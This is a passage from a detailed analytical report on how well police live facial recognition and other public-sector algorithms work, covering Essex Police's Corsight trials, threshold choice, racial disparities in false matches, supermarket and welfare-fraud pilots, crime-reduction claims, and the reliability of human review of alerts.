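In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past live facial recognition cameras that Essex Police were operating from vans in Chelmsford. The system correctly identified 50.7 per cent of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False matches were extremely rare.

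Four of the six false matches in the test involved Black people. The researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone", according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, which quotes the study, reports that Black actors accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8 per cent.

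If ethnicity had no effect on false matches, each would have a 23.8 per cent chance of involving a Black person. The chance of exactly four out of six would be 15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762², or 2.8 per cent, where 15 is the number of ways to choose four matches from six. Including the chances of five and six, the chance of at least four would be 3.2 per cent. Rounding the Black share up to a quarter raises that chance to 3.8 per cent.

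That is below the usual 5 per cent threshold, but if one of the four had involved a white person instead, the same calculation would give 15 per cent. The calculation also treats the six matches as independent, and the laboratory test shows why they may not be. If one Black actor who resembled someone on the watchlist had set off all four, and two other people had set off one each, then one of three misidentified people would be Black, which would happen by chance more than half the time. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

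The Cambridge result is weak evidence by itself, but it points the same way as the laboratory's much clearer result at lower thresholds. Together they make it likely that Corsight's software more often mistakes Black people for someone else, though the size of the difference at threshold 55 is very uncertain. Two accounts of the tests are therefore too reassuring. Jennings summarises the Cambridge result as showing no disparity in incorrect identification, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, which explains how the force interpreted both tests, states that neither found evidence of disproportionate false matches.

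The trial also found that the system correctly identified Black people on the watchlist more often than white people, by about ten percentage points, and men more often than women. In the laboratory, the gap between Black and white participants was about three points in the same direction, and was not statistically significant.

People disagree about how much this second difference matters. The laboratory argues that a false alert generally affects someone more than a missed match does, and that a wanted person has no right to be overlooked. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the cameras in Essex was more likely to be identified if Black, and that this warranted further investigation. His concern is equal enforcement. If two people are wanted for the same offence, their chances of arrest should not depend on how well the software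 recognises faces like theirs.

### Why the two tests gave such different results

The gap between 89 and 50.7 per cent is too large to be due to chance. Even if each of the 188 actors had walked past only once, the margin of error would have been about seven points either way. The length of the watchlist can't explain the gap, because the TPIR barely depends on it. The laboratory also didn't leave out walks on which the software found no face, since it used the barcode records to account for them.

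Differences in the images probably explain part of the gap. The laboratory test used footage from the Metropolitan Police's study, much of it filmed in July sunshine, and studio-quality photographs taken the same day. The light in Chelmsford in February would have been weaker, and the actors there walked past Essex's own cameras. The Cambridge researchers also set out to examine the effect of anything covering the face. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found that blur, low resolution and a turned head increased both missed and false matches, by amounts that varied with race and sex.

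The software may have differed too. The laboratory tested Apollo 4, but Jennings's account of the Cambridge trial names only the supplier. Corsight later told the force that it had changed the algorithm in response to the Cambridge results.

Essex Police produced a little more evidence after a false alert in Southend on 19 October 2024, when it replayed that day's footage with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The software had raised five alerts on the day, four of them correct. In the replay it flagged those five people and four more, who looked to staff like people on the watchlist. If they were, the system had originally found only half of the listed people it could have found, which is much closer to the Cambridge result. By the laboratory's figures, lowering the threshold that far should raise the TPIR only from 89 to 95 per cent. But those figures also imply about eight false alerts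 at threshold 40 for a crowd and watchlist of that size, so some or all of the four extra people may not have been on the watchlist. Jennings describes the visual comparison as not conclusive.

An independent committee that advises Essex's public services on data ethics suggested that the police bring the two research teams together to find out why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). This was good advice, but the force did not explain the gap in its published account of the tests. The Cambridge figure is the better guide to what Essex could expect at the time, because it came from the force's own equipment on an Essex street. The laboratory figure is better for comparing products, because every product can be tested on the same 3,988 walks.

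The true positive identification rate (TPIR) covers only wanted people who pass through the cameras' zone, so it doesn't give the chance of finding a wanted person who is somewhere in town. *Predicting Success of Live Facial Recognition Operational Deployments* (2024), a mathematical study of crowds, treats the chance that someone at the location will enter the zone as a separate problem. If half of the wanted people at the location enter it, a TPIR of 89 per cent means finding about 45 out of every 100 of them, and a TPIR of 50.7 per cent means finding about 25.

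### Choosing a threshold

Essex Police first tested the software on their own officers, over two days in July 2024. It produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45, but the force chose 55 for its deployments to reduce the risk further. The laboratory later estimated that a threshold of 45 gives one false alert in 8,300 with a list of 1,800. A test with a few hundred walks would probably miss an error that rare, so the force's caution was sensible.

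After receiving the two outside studies, Essex Police had to decide again where to set the threshold. The Cambridge researchers had recommended lowering it. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised the force not to go below 50 unless there was an exceptional need to find people, and not to go above 55, because the system would miss more offenders. The force could go down to 51, but he thought that identifying 1.7 per cent more people was not necessarily worth a 0.23 per cent increase in false alarms.

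The published advice does not give the watchlist size for that last figure, but it must be 180,000 images. With 18,000 images, the FPIR at threshold 50 is only about 0.05 per cent, so lowering the threshold to 51 cannot add 0.23 points. With 180,000 images, the FPIR is 0.17 per cent at threshold 55 and 0.52 per cent at 50, and about 0.40 per cent at 51 fits between them.

Essex's lists are about a ninetieth of that size. In a crowd of 100,000, an increase of 0.23 percentage points would mean 230 more false alerts, but with a list of 2,000, the expected increase is two or three. Applying the adviser's figure directly to an Essex street would therefore overestimate the extra false alerts from a lower threshold by a factor of about ninety.

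The benefit is also small. The sixteen deployments on the force's website produced 145 alerts from about 281,000 faces, or roughly 52 per 100,000. If the software was finding 89 per cent of the listed people who passed, there were about 58 of them per 100,000 faces, and finding another 1.7 per cent would add one person. The force would gain about one correct alert for every two or three extra false ones. Taylor's conclusion is still reasonable once the watchlist size is corrected.

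It depends, though, on the software achieving the laboratory's TPIR on the street. If it finds nearly nine in ten listed people there, lowering the threshold would find few more. If it misses half of them, many may have scores just below 55, and a small reduction could find a lot more. The unexplained gap between the two tests therefore matters to the choice of threshold. Essex could investigate it by recording everyone's scores in another staged trial and counting the correct matches between 50 and 55.

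### What zero false alerts can prove

Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 when they resumed deployments in 2026. In the first 22 deployments, the cameras scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, none of them false, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

353,000 faces would produce about 62 false alerts at the laboratory's rate for a watchlist of 18,000, and about six at its rate for a watchlist of 1,800, which is much closer to the length of Essex's lists. If the true average were six, a run with no false alerts would happen about once in 400 tries, so the result is better than the laboratory test predicted.

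A system that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n faces is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3 divided by n, a result known as the rule of three. For 353,000 faces with no errors, the bound is about 1 in 118,000.

The rate might be lower in Essex than in the laboratory for innocent reasons. Black and Asian people each made up about a third of the laboratory's filler images, and most of its false alerts at lower thresholds were on Black participants. A watchlist and crowd with a larger share of white people would probably produce fewer false alerts. The five alerts that one woman set off may also have made the laboratory's estimate too high.

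The bound is valid only if the police recognised every false alert. Of the 173 alerts, 143 led to interventions. In the other 30 cases, officers may never have established who the person was, because Essex Police can record an alert as true from the two images alone, as the national guidance also allows. If one of those 30 alerts was false, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 74,000. The force's website also lists one deployment with no incorrect alerts and one "incorrect intervention". Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or staff may have recorded a false alert in the wrong column.

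Errors in counting faces can matter just as much. Jennings reports four false alerts from 2,586,230 faces in the force's first 76 deployments, or one in about 650,000. The force's website gives the same numbers of false alerts and deployments but puts the number of faces at more than 108,000, which would make the rate one in 27,000. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports that the first 38 deployments had scanned 383,356 faces by early 2025, so the smaller number can't be the total.

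The four false alerts also show a limit of the laboratory test. No false alert in that test scored above 61, but one of Essex's scored 75.46. The watchlist image was a side view of a missing child, and the person officers stopped looked very similar. On its website, the force attributes all four errors to poor-quality images, but Jennings records that this picture was well above the recommended file size. The laboratory's filler images were all custody photographs, which are supposed to show the face from the front. A family's picture of a missing child can be quite different, and a test without such pictures cannot measure how often they cause mistakes.

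### Accurate per face, wrong per alert

The Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition are the best-known example of a system that made few errors per face but whose alerts were mostly wrong. The force ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019, and *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) examines how it conducted them. In the six trials that researchers observed, the software produced 42 matches that could be assessed, of which eight were correct, according to Privacy SOS, an American privacy site.

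The system's precision was 19 per cent, meaning that 19 per cent of its alerts were correct. Pacific Standard's *What Can We Learn From a Flawed Live Facial Recognition Experiment?* reported that the system got it wrong 81 per cent of the time. A supporter could have divided the wrong matches by the number of faces scanned instead and arrived at a tiny error rate. Computer Weekly reported that earlier versions of the software, made by the Japanese company NEC, averaged one false positive per 1,000 faces with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000. At that rate, 34 wrong matches would need a crowd of about 34,000, and the trial could be called 99.9 per cent accurate per face even though 81 per cent of its alerts were wrong.

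The rate per face, which is the chance of being falsely matched, matters more to a person walking past than to the officer. Someone deciding whether to send the van out at all needs to know how many wanted people it finds. British Transport Police's pilot at London stations scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate per face was very low, but the precision was zero and the police found nobody.

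The Metropolitan Police's recent figures are good by either measure. *The Watching Cut*, from morganhalewriter's personal newsletter, reports that the force had 2,077 alerts between September 2024 and September 2025. With ten confirmed false alerts, precision would be about 99.5 per cent. Better software partly explains the improvement. NEC's later version produced one false positive in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, roughly twenty times better than its predecessors after adjusting for list length. The higher precision also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past and on whether officers recognise false alerts.

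### Borrowed thresholds and borrowed tests

Each company's algorithm calculates similarity in its own way, so a score of 0.6 from one does not mean the same as a score of 0.6 from another. Essex Police nevertheless wrote in an early impact assessment that they would set their threshold "at 0.6 or above" to achieve equal false positive rates across groups. According to Biometric Update, Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's NeoFace V4, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use.

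On NEC's scale, false positives increased at 0.58 and 0.56, and Black people were wrongly matched more often. South Wales Police usually use 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. Essex used 55 on Corsight's scale, which would have been a worrying setting for NEC's software, but the laboratory later judged it fair for Corsight's. The number Essex borrowed would have been safe in this case, though it would have missed a few more wanted people. The force could not have known that when it wrote the assessment, because nobody had yet run the same test on its own software.

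During the purchase, the supplier had given Essex other test results, including some it attributed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute. These showed false match rates of 1 in 1,000 for white men, 1 in 2,000 for white women and about 1 in 900 for Black women. Jennings presents the gap between the highest and lowest rates as just six in 10,000 comparisons, which is small in absolute terms, but the highest rate is more than double the lowest.

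The results also came from a very different setting. NIST counted errors per comparison of two faces, whereas live facial recognition compares every passer-by with the whole watchlist. If one comparison in 1,000 produced a false match, a watchlist of 2,000 would trigger alerts for more than four-fifths of passers-by. The laboratory's result at threshold 55 was about one false match in 100 million comparisons. A test that allows 100,000 times as many false matches per comparison cannot show how errors will be distributed on the street. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues more broadly against relying on NIST's benchmark to predict performance in real settings, though it accepts that the benchmark is useful for tracking progress.

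Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the figures from the supplier, Corsight, or its claim to have the least biased algorithm available. The February 2026 version of Essex Police's assessment still included the figures. An officer could have asked NIST for the original result before signing the contract.

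Updating the same product creates a similar problem. Corsight says it has reduced the disparity the Cambridge researchers found and is working on further changes. An algorithm that recognises more white faces at threshold 55 may also give strangers higher scores, so the old false alert rate may no longer apply. The laboratory could run the new version on the 2022 footage, as it did for Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, and Essex could repeat the Chelmsford trial before deploying the update.

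## Testing whether the system does better than current practice

A police force can know how often its cameras recognise wanted people without knowing whether the cameras help it arrest more of them. *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (Yeung and Li, 2025) distinguishes a system's functional performance (how well it does its immediate task) from its operational effectiveness (whether it helps the organisation achieve something useful). Identification rates measure functional performance. To measure operational effectiveness, an organisation has to compare the system with its current staff and methods.

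The comparison needs similar cases or places, some with the system and some without it, and an outcome that the organisation chose before it saw the results. If the organisation chooses the outcome afterwards, almost anything can look like success. During the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition, officers took people's avoidance of the cameras as a sign that the technology was disrupting crime, so both arrests and avoidance counted in its favour.

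A test also has to define what "without the system" means. The van and officers at a live facial recognition deployment might deter crime even with the software switched off, so comparing a deployment with an ordinary day measures the combined effect of the van, officers and software. To isolate the software's effect, a force would have to send the same van and officers out on other days with the cameras off.

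### Three designs and their errors

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign places, days or cases either to get the system or to serve as a comparison group. Any other difference between the two groups is then due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. It may be very large if each group has only a few places. Spillover can also distort the results. If cameras push thieves into a nearby street that is in the comparison group, the cameras will look more effective than they are.

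With matched controls, somebody picks comparison places that resemble the ones with the system. They can match the places on size or past crime, but not on things nobody recorded, such as an energetic shop manager who volunteered for the trial and would have reduced theft anyway. Comparing changes instead of levels removes any difference that stays constant over time:

effect = (after ÷ before, with the system) ÷ (after ÷ before, without it) − 1

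If crime falls by 10 per cent where the system is in use and by 8 per cent elsewhere, the effect is 0.90 ÷ 0.92 − 1, a fall of about 2 per cent.

A before-and-after count leaves out places without the system, so it can't separate the system's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. It is especially misleading where crime was high to begin with. Crime varies from year to year, so a place chosen after an unusually bad year will often improve without any help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

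Every design also needs enough events. If crimes happen independently of one another, a count of 100 typically varies by about ten (the square root of 100) in either direction, so a fall from 100 to 90 could easily be due to chance. A count of 10,000 typically varies by about 100, so chance would almost never reduce it by a tenth.

### Predictive policing in Shreveport and Los Angeles

Police had tested predictive software with randomised trials before live facial recognition became common. In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried a statistical model that predicted where property crime was likely. Three of the city's police districts, chosen at random, used the predictions to direct their operations for about seven months, while three others kept using conventional maps of recent crime. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, found no statistically significant difference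 in property crime between the two groups.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Six districts can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if the districts with the software had recorded the three best results, that outcome would have occurred by chance one time in 20. The district commanders also followed the plan to different degrees, so it is hard to tell whether the predictions were useless or the police used them too little.

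A trial in Los Angeles randomised days instead of districts, which gave the researchers far more units to compare. Each day, officers received a map from either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, so the trial compared the algorithm directly with current practice. The algorithm predicted the locations of more crimes than the analyst did. The researchers also reported that patrols using its maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent. However, they estimated that reduction from the time officers spent in the marked areas, which was not randomised. Some of the researchers had also founded the company that sold the software.

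*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites the Shreveport evaluation among others and concludes that tools of this kind have not been shown to prevent crime. The Los Angeles result is evidence against that conclusion, but it is not strong enough to overturn it. Forecasting crime more accurately than an analyst is an improvement in functional performance, but it helps the public only if officers can do something useful when they reach the forecast location.

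### Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a co-operative with more than 300 grocery stores, tested facial recognition with a proper comparison group in 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner had recommended the trial to find out whether the technology reduced serious retail crime effectively compared with less intrusive options (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, 2025). The cameras ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September. According to the company's notes on the method, published by Scoop, a similar number of control stores had no cameras, and stores did not share information with each other.

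Scarlatti, an independent analytics firm, estimated that the technology reduced serious harmful behaviour by about 16 per cent. RNZ (2024) reported that this amounted to about 100 events, including assaults, abuse and disorderly conduct. On those figures, the 25 stores would have had about 625 events without the cameras and had about 525 with them, or about four fewer per store over seven months.

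If the control stores recorded about 625 events and all the events were independent, the 95 per cent range around the estimated 16 per cent reduction would run from about 6 to about 25 per cent. Stores differ and one offender can cause several incidents, so the real range is probably wider. The cameras probably did some good, but the true reduction could be well above or below 16 per cent.

The estimate depends on what staff chose to report. They logged incidents in Auror, a software platform for recording retail crime, and presumably knew whether their store had facial recognition. Some may have reported more incidents because they expected the system to catch the offender next time, which would have hidden part of the benefit. The estimate could also be off if managers chose which stores got the cameras, because those stores might have been about to improve for other reasons.

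Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reported that Foodstuffs had used facial recognition since at least 2018 and had it in 29 stores by November 2022, so some trial stores may not have had a clean period without it for comparison. Nobody can count prevented assaults directly, so the whole estimate depends on how many events Foodstuffs expected in the trial stores. Consumer NZ asked the company for that number before Scarlatti finished its evaluation, but the company did not answer.

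About half of the 1,742 alerts led staff to approach the person, and Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributed about half of the reduction to those approaches. On these figures, staff prevented one serious event for roughly every 17 approaches. The rest of the reduction must have had another cause, perhaps that offenders avoided stores they knew had the cameras.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner counted 1,208 of the 1,742 alerts (69 per cent) as confirmed matches. Foodstuffs had earlier claimed that the system "successfully identified" more than 1,747 offenders, which exceeds the number of alerts. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*, staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those shoppers to leave. That is about one mistake per hundred approaches, or one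 for every eleven serious events prevented.

The Commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion on privacy was high because the cameras scanned everyone who came in, but he thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. For example, the system deleted 99.999 per cent of its 226 million scans within a minute. He also judged the technology "effective at reducing harmful behaviour", but required further improvements before Foodstuffs could make it permanent or extend it to more stores. He could not tell from the comparison whether extra security guards would have done as well, because the control stores had none.

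Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* also reports no detectable change in sales at the trial stores relative to the company's other stores. This is useful evidence about whether customers stayed away, though people with no other supermarket nearby may have disliked the cameras and shopped there anyway.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set a harder test for its welfare fraud model than most organisations do. Staff there check welfare applications for mistakes and send doubtful ones to an investigator, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city built the model, Smart Check, to do the initial screening. Before the live pilot, officials wrote down four aims: fewer investigations, a higher share of rejections among the people investigated, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better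 results than caseworkers. These aims appear in internal documents that journalists obtained for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is designed to let people see how each piece of information affects the score. It used 15 pieces of information about an applicant. None was a legally protected characteristic such as gender or ethnicity, but the designers knew that some might be correlated with one. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

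The city trained the model on its own past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' decisions. Those cases also differed from the ones the model would screen in use. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, but in ordinary screening they flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare.

#### The bias tests

The city and Lighthouse Reports compared the model's mistakes across groups. For Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the original model produced these results:

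| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong alerts, as a share of all alerts | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, since alerts about them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

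No adjustment could have made all four equal. For any group, the measures obey this equation:

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [w ÷ (1 − w)] × d

Here f is the share of people flagged among those who did not need investigating, p is the share of the group who did need it, w is the share of alerts that are wrong, and d is the share of people needing investigation whom the model flags. The table implies that p was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch ones. If d and w were the same for both groups, the model would have to flag a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, unless it raised no wrong alerts.

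The city then ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Human experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Overall, the model treated vulnerable groups worse than the staff did.

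To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. Afterwards, the gap in wrongful alerts between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and people without children grew, which nobody had intended.

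By then, the model appeared to do better than caseworkers. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assessed applications better than a member of staff. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed the early results had vindicated the city's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center.

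#### The live pilot and the decision to stop

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new application, and this time an alert could lead to a real investigation. The model was biased again, mostly in the opposite direction. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number rose, and an investigation was barely more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers did the screening. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

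Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Three months of applications would have given the city fewer cases in each group, so chance may explain some of the reversal. Privacy law also prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to rely on totals that the city calculated. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures.

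The pilot was seriously flawed as a comparison because Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. Nobody knew how the caseworkers would have judged the same applications, so the city had to compare the model with their earlier record. Welfare applications are easy to randomise because they arrive one at a time. The city could have sent half to the model and half to caseworkers, then had investigators examine a sample from each group without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had chosen it.

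Even so, the evidence was good enough to support the decision to stop, largely because the city had set its aims beforehand. Amsterdam had promised its residents fewer and better-aimed investigations, and Smart Check delivered neither. An agency that had not promised fewer investigations could have called the result a success and kept the system, because more investigations with about the same success rate would find more problem applications.

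### Crime in Croydon and Essex

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran a pilot in Croydon, a busy town centre in south London, using live facial recognition there without a van for the first time. The force made 170 arrests and said the technology had reduced crime by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls by 21 per cent, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*. The headline results did not include a comparison with a control group.

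Comparing the same months avoids seasonal differences, but a before-and-after count still cannot separate the cameras' effect from a wider change in crime. If crime in similar London town centres fell by 8 per cent over the same period, a fall of less than 3 per cent could be attributed to the cameras. The cameras might have had a larger effect than the force reported if crime rose in those other centres. The Metropolitan Police could make this comparison because they record crime in every part of London.

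The choice of site makes the result harder to interpret. The police picked Croydon because it had high crime and earlier facial recognition deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. High crime makes regression to the mean more likely, which would exaggerate the benefit. But if the earlier deployments had already reduced crime, comparing the pilot with the previous year would understate the benefit of facial recognition.

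An article in The Spectator Australia argues that the fall probably shows that the cameras deterred crime. That is difficult to believe without further explanation, because the cameras ran for so little time. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 170 arrests take about 99 hours, which is just over 2 per cent of the six months. Even if crime was three times as frequent as usual while the cameras were running, only about 7 per cent of it would have happened then, so preventing all of it would not have reduced the total by 10.5 per cent.

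If the cameras did cause the fall, most of the effect must have come while they were off. People may avoid a street with fixed cameras even then, because they don't know when the police are using them. The arrests may also have prevented some crime, since more than 60 per cent of those arrested had committed their offences in Croydon and some might have offended there again. A force could test for both effects by checking whether crime fell most near the cameras and whether it fell further after each group of arrests.

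University of Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey studied whether deployments in Essex affect crime. Their report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, also includes the Chelmsford accuracy trial and a study of watchlists. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says the researchers found "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployments. Essex Police's explanation of the research discusses accuracy and fairness at length but doesn't mention crime, even though deterrence is in the report's title.

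How much this finding counts against the cameras depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. Biometric Update reported that the force had made 77 deployments by the end of August 2025, two months after the research period ended. Suppose each took place in a town centre that has ten crimes on an ordinary day, and the researchers compared all 77 days with 77 similar days without cameras. If the cameras had no effect, the researchers would expect about 770 crimes in each group. The cameras would have to reduce crime by about 14 per cent for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The study would miss a fall of 10.5 per cent, the figure from Croydon, nearly half the time. With fewer deployments or quieter towns, it would be even less likely to detect a fall of that size.

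The Essex finding is therefore evidence against a large effect on crime, but it is little help in judging whether there is a small one. It also weakens the idea that many offenders stay away from a town when the van visits. Essex Police normally publish the date and place of a deployment several days ahead, so offenders can stay away, and if many did, crime on those days should drop noticeably.

### Whether arrests are the benefit

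Yeung and Li examined four European trials of live facial recognition from 2016 to 2020 and concluded that its supposed benefit to the police, finding and catching more wanted people, "has not been systematically tested". In Berlin and Nice, the police tested the software mainly on volunteers, so neither trial could show whether they would catch more criminals. The Berlin trial carefully compared three suppliers' products at a railway station. In its first phase, 312 volunteers carried transmitters that recorded where they were, so the testers could count missed matches as well as false ones. In Nice, eight volunteers took part in the test of identity checks, and the city's report declared the three-day trial a success.

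London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police tested live facial recognition by searching for people who were actually wanted, so their trials could have shown whether it did better than current practice. Across ten London deployments, officers stopped people after 27 alerts, confirmed ten as correct and made nine arrests. Most of the arrests came after the force had enlarged its watchlist from about 250 people to more than 2,000, so the later results reflected the larger list as well as experience with the software. In Wales, where the police ran 69 trials, university researchers could not quantify any effect on crime prevention. The Metropolitan Police adopted the technology permanently in January 2020.

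Yeung and Li criticised the design of these trials, and the larger number of arrests since then does not resolve that criticism. Neither British force compared its results with what the same officers would have achieved by ordinary methods. In 2026 the policing minister admitted that the Home Office had not formally compared the cameras with traditional methods, which suggests that this comparison was still missing.

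Police usually argue that catching wanted people is part of their job, so each arrest is a benefit whether or not the crime rate changes. Essex Police report more than 120 arrests since August 2024, including for robbery, serious sexual offences and breaches of court orders. The Home Office attributes more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025 to the cameras, according to Wilding and Booth. Essex Police compare the software to an officer standing on a high street with 1,000 photographs, trying to recognise each person who walks by.

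The police are right that an arrest can matter without reducing crime, for example to a victim who has waited years for a trial. But a total of arrests includes people whom officers would soon have found anyway. In Croydon, one arrest was of a woman who had been wanted for more than 20 years for failing to appear in court over an assault. Ordinary methods had failed to find her, so her arrest counts as a gain from the cameras. Another was of a man wanted for rape over an incident in November. The pilot ended in March, so he had been wanted for a few months at most, and detectives might have caught him the following week. The cameras would still have helped by catching him a week sooner, but that is a much smaller benefit than finding someone who had been wanted for 20 years.

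The high-street comparison has a similar problem, because police don't look for wanted people by standing on a corner with 1,000 photographs. They visit home addresses, speak to relatives and wait for the person to come to their attention again. Facial recognition has to do better than those methods for the same amount of officer time, and a comparison with an officer checking faces against photographs would not show whether it does.

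A force could test this with its existing records. It could take everyone eligible for a watchlist, put a random half of them on it, and count how many people in each half it arrested within three months, by any method. The difference would be the number of arrests the cameras had added, and the arrest dates would show how much sooner arrests came with the cameras. The force could put all dangerous suspects on the list, since leaving them off would be indefensible, and randomise only the less serious cases.

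A police force could test its camera vans by randomising where they go. No force has enough vans to cover every town every day, so most towns already go without one on any given day. Drawing lots among equally suitable towns and dates would therefore create a comparison group without withdrawing the cameras from anyone. The force could then use its records to check whether crime changed and how many officer hours each additional arrest took.

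## How well people check the machine's alerts

Police forces often answer doubts about facial recognition by pointing out that an officer checks every alert. That officer can accept a false alert or reject a true one, and the force can measure how often each mistake happens, as it does for the software.

### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose a system produces F false alerts and T true ones. If reviewers reject a share r of the false alerts, F × (1 − r) wrong interventions remain. If they also reject a share m of the true ones, T × (1 − m) true alerts remain.

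Essex Police's 353,000 faces would have produced 62 false alerts at the National Physical Laboratory's rate for a watchlist of 18,000. The force recorded 173 true alerts. If reviewers rejected 80 per cent of the false alerts (r) and 10 per cent of the true ones (m), figures chosen purely for illustration, they would reject about 50 false alerts and let 12 through. They would also reject 17 true alerts and keep 156. Precision would rise from 74 to 93 per cent.

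The same reviewers would offer a worse trade-off for the Metropolitan Police, who reported ten false alerts out of 2,077. They would prevent eight wrong interventions but discard about 207 correct matches. When the software is rarely wrong, even a small m adds far more mistakes than a high r removes. A chief constable might still accept this, since a wrongful stop harms an innocent person and the police may get another chance to find a suspect.

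Reviewers can't recover anyone the software has missed. If it identifies 89 per cent of the listed people who walk past and reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of those alerts, the police are left with correct alerts for about 80 per cent of those people. Nobody normally learns how often reviewers wrongly reject alerts, because the police don't stop a wanted person whose alert a reviewer has rejected.

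### False matches are the hard cases

A reviewer who does well in training may do much worse on real alerts. The software raises an alert when it finds two similar faces, so its false alerts tend to show the strangers who look most alike. The relevant measure is how often reviewers reject the software's wrong matches.

A training test might contain 100 pairs of different people, 90 easy to tell apart and ten close lookalikes. A reviewer who rejects 98 per cent of the easy pairs and half of the lookalikes would score 93 per cent. At that rate, 62 false alerts would lead to about four wrong interventions. But if all 62 were lookalikes, the reviewer would accept half of them, leading to 31 wrong interventions.

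White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lookalikes that software had chosen. They copied a task from the Australian Passport Office, where staff check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. The software came from Cognitec, the German company that also supplies the search software for Britain's Police National Database. It searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest faces. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only strangers. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the match or decide that there wasn't one.

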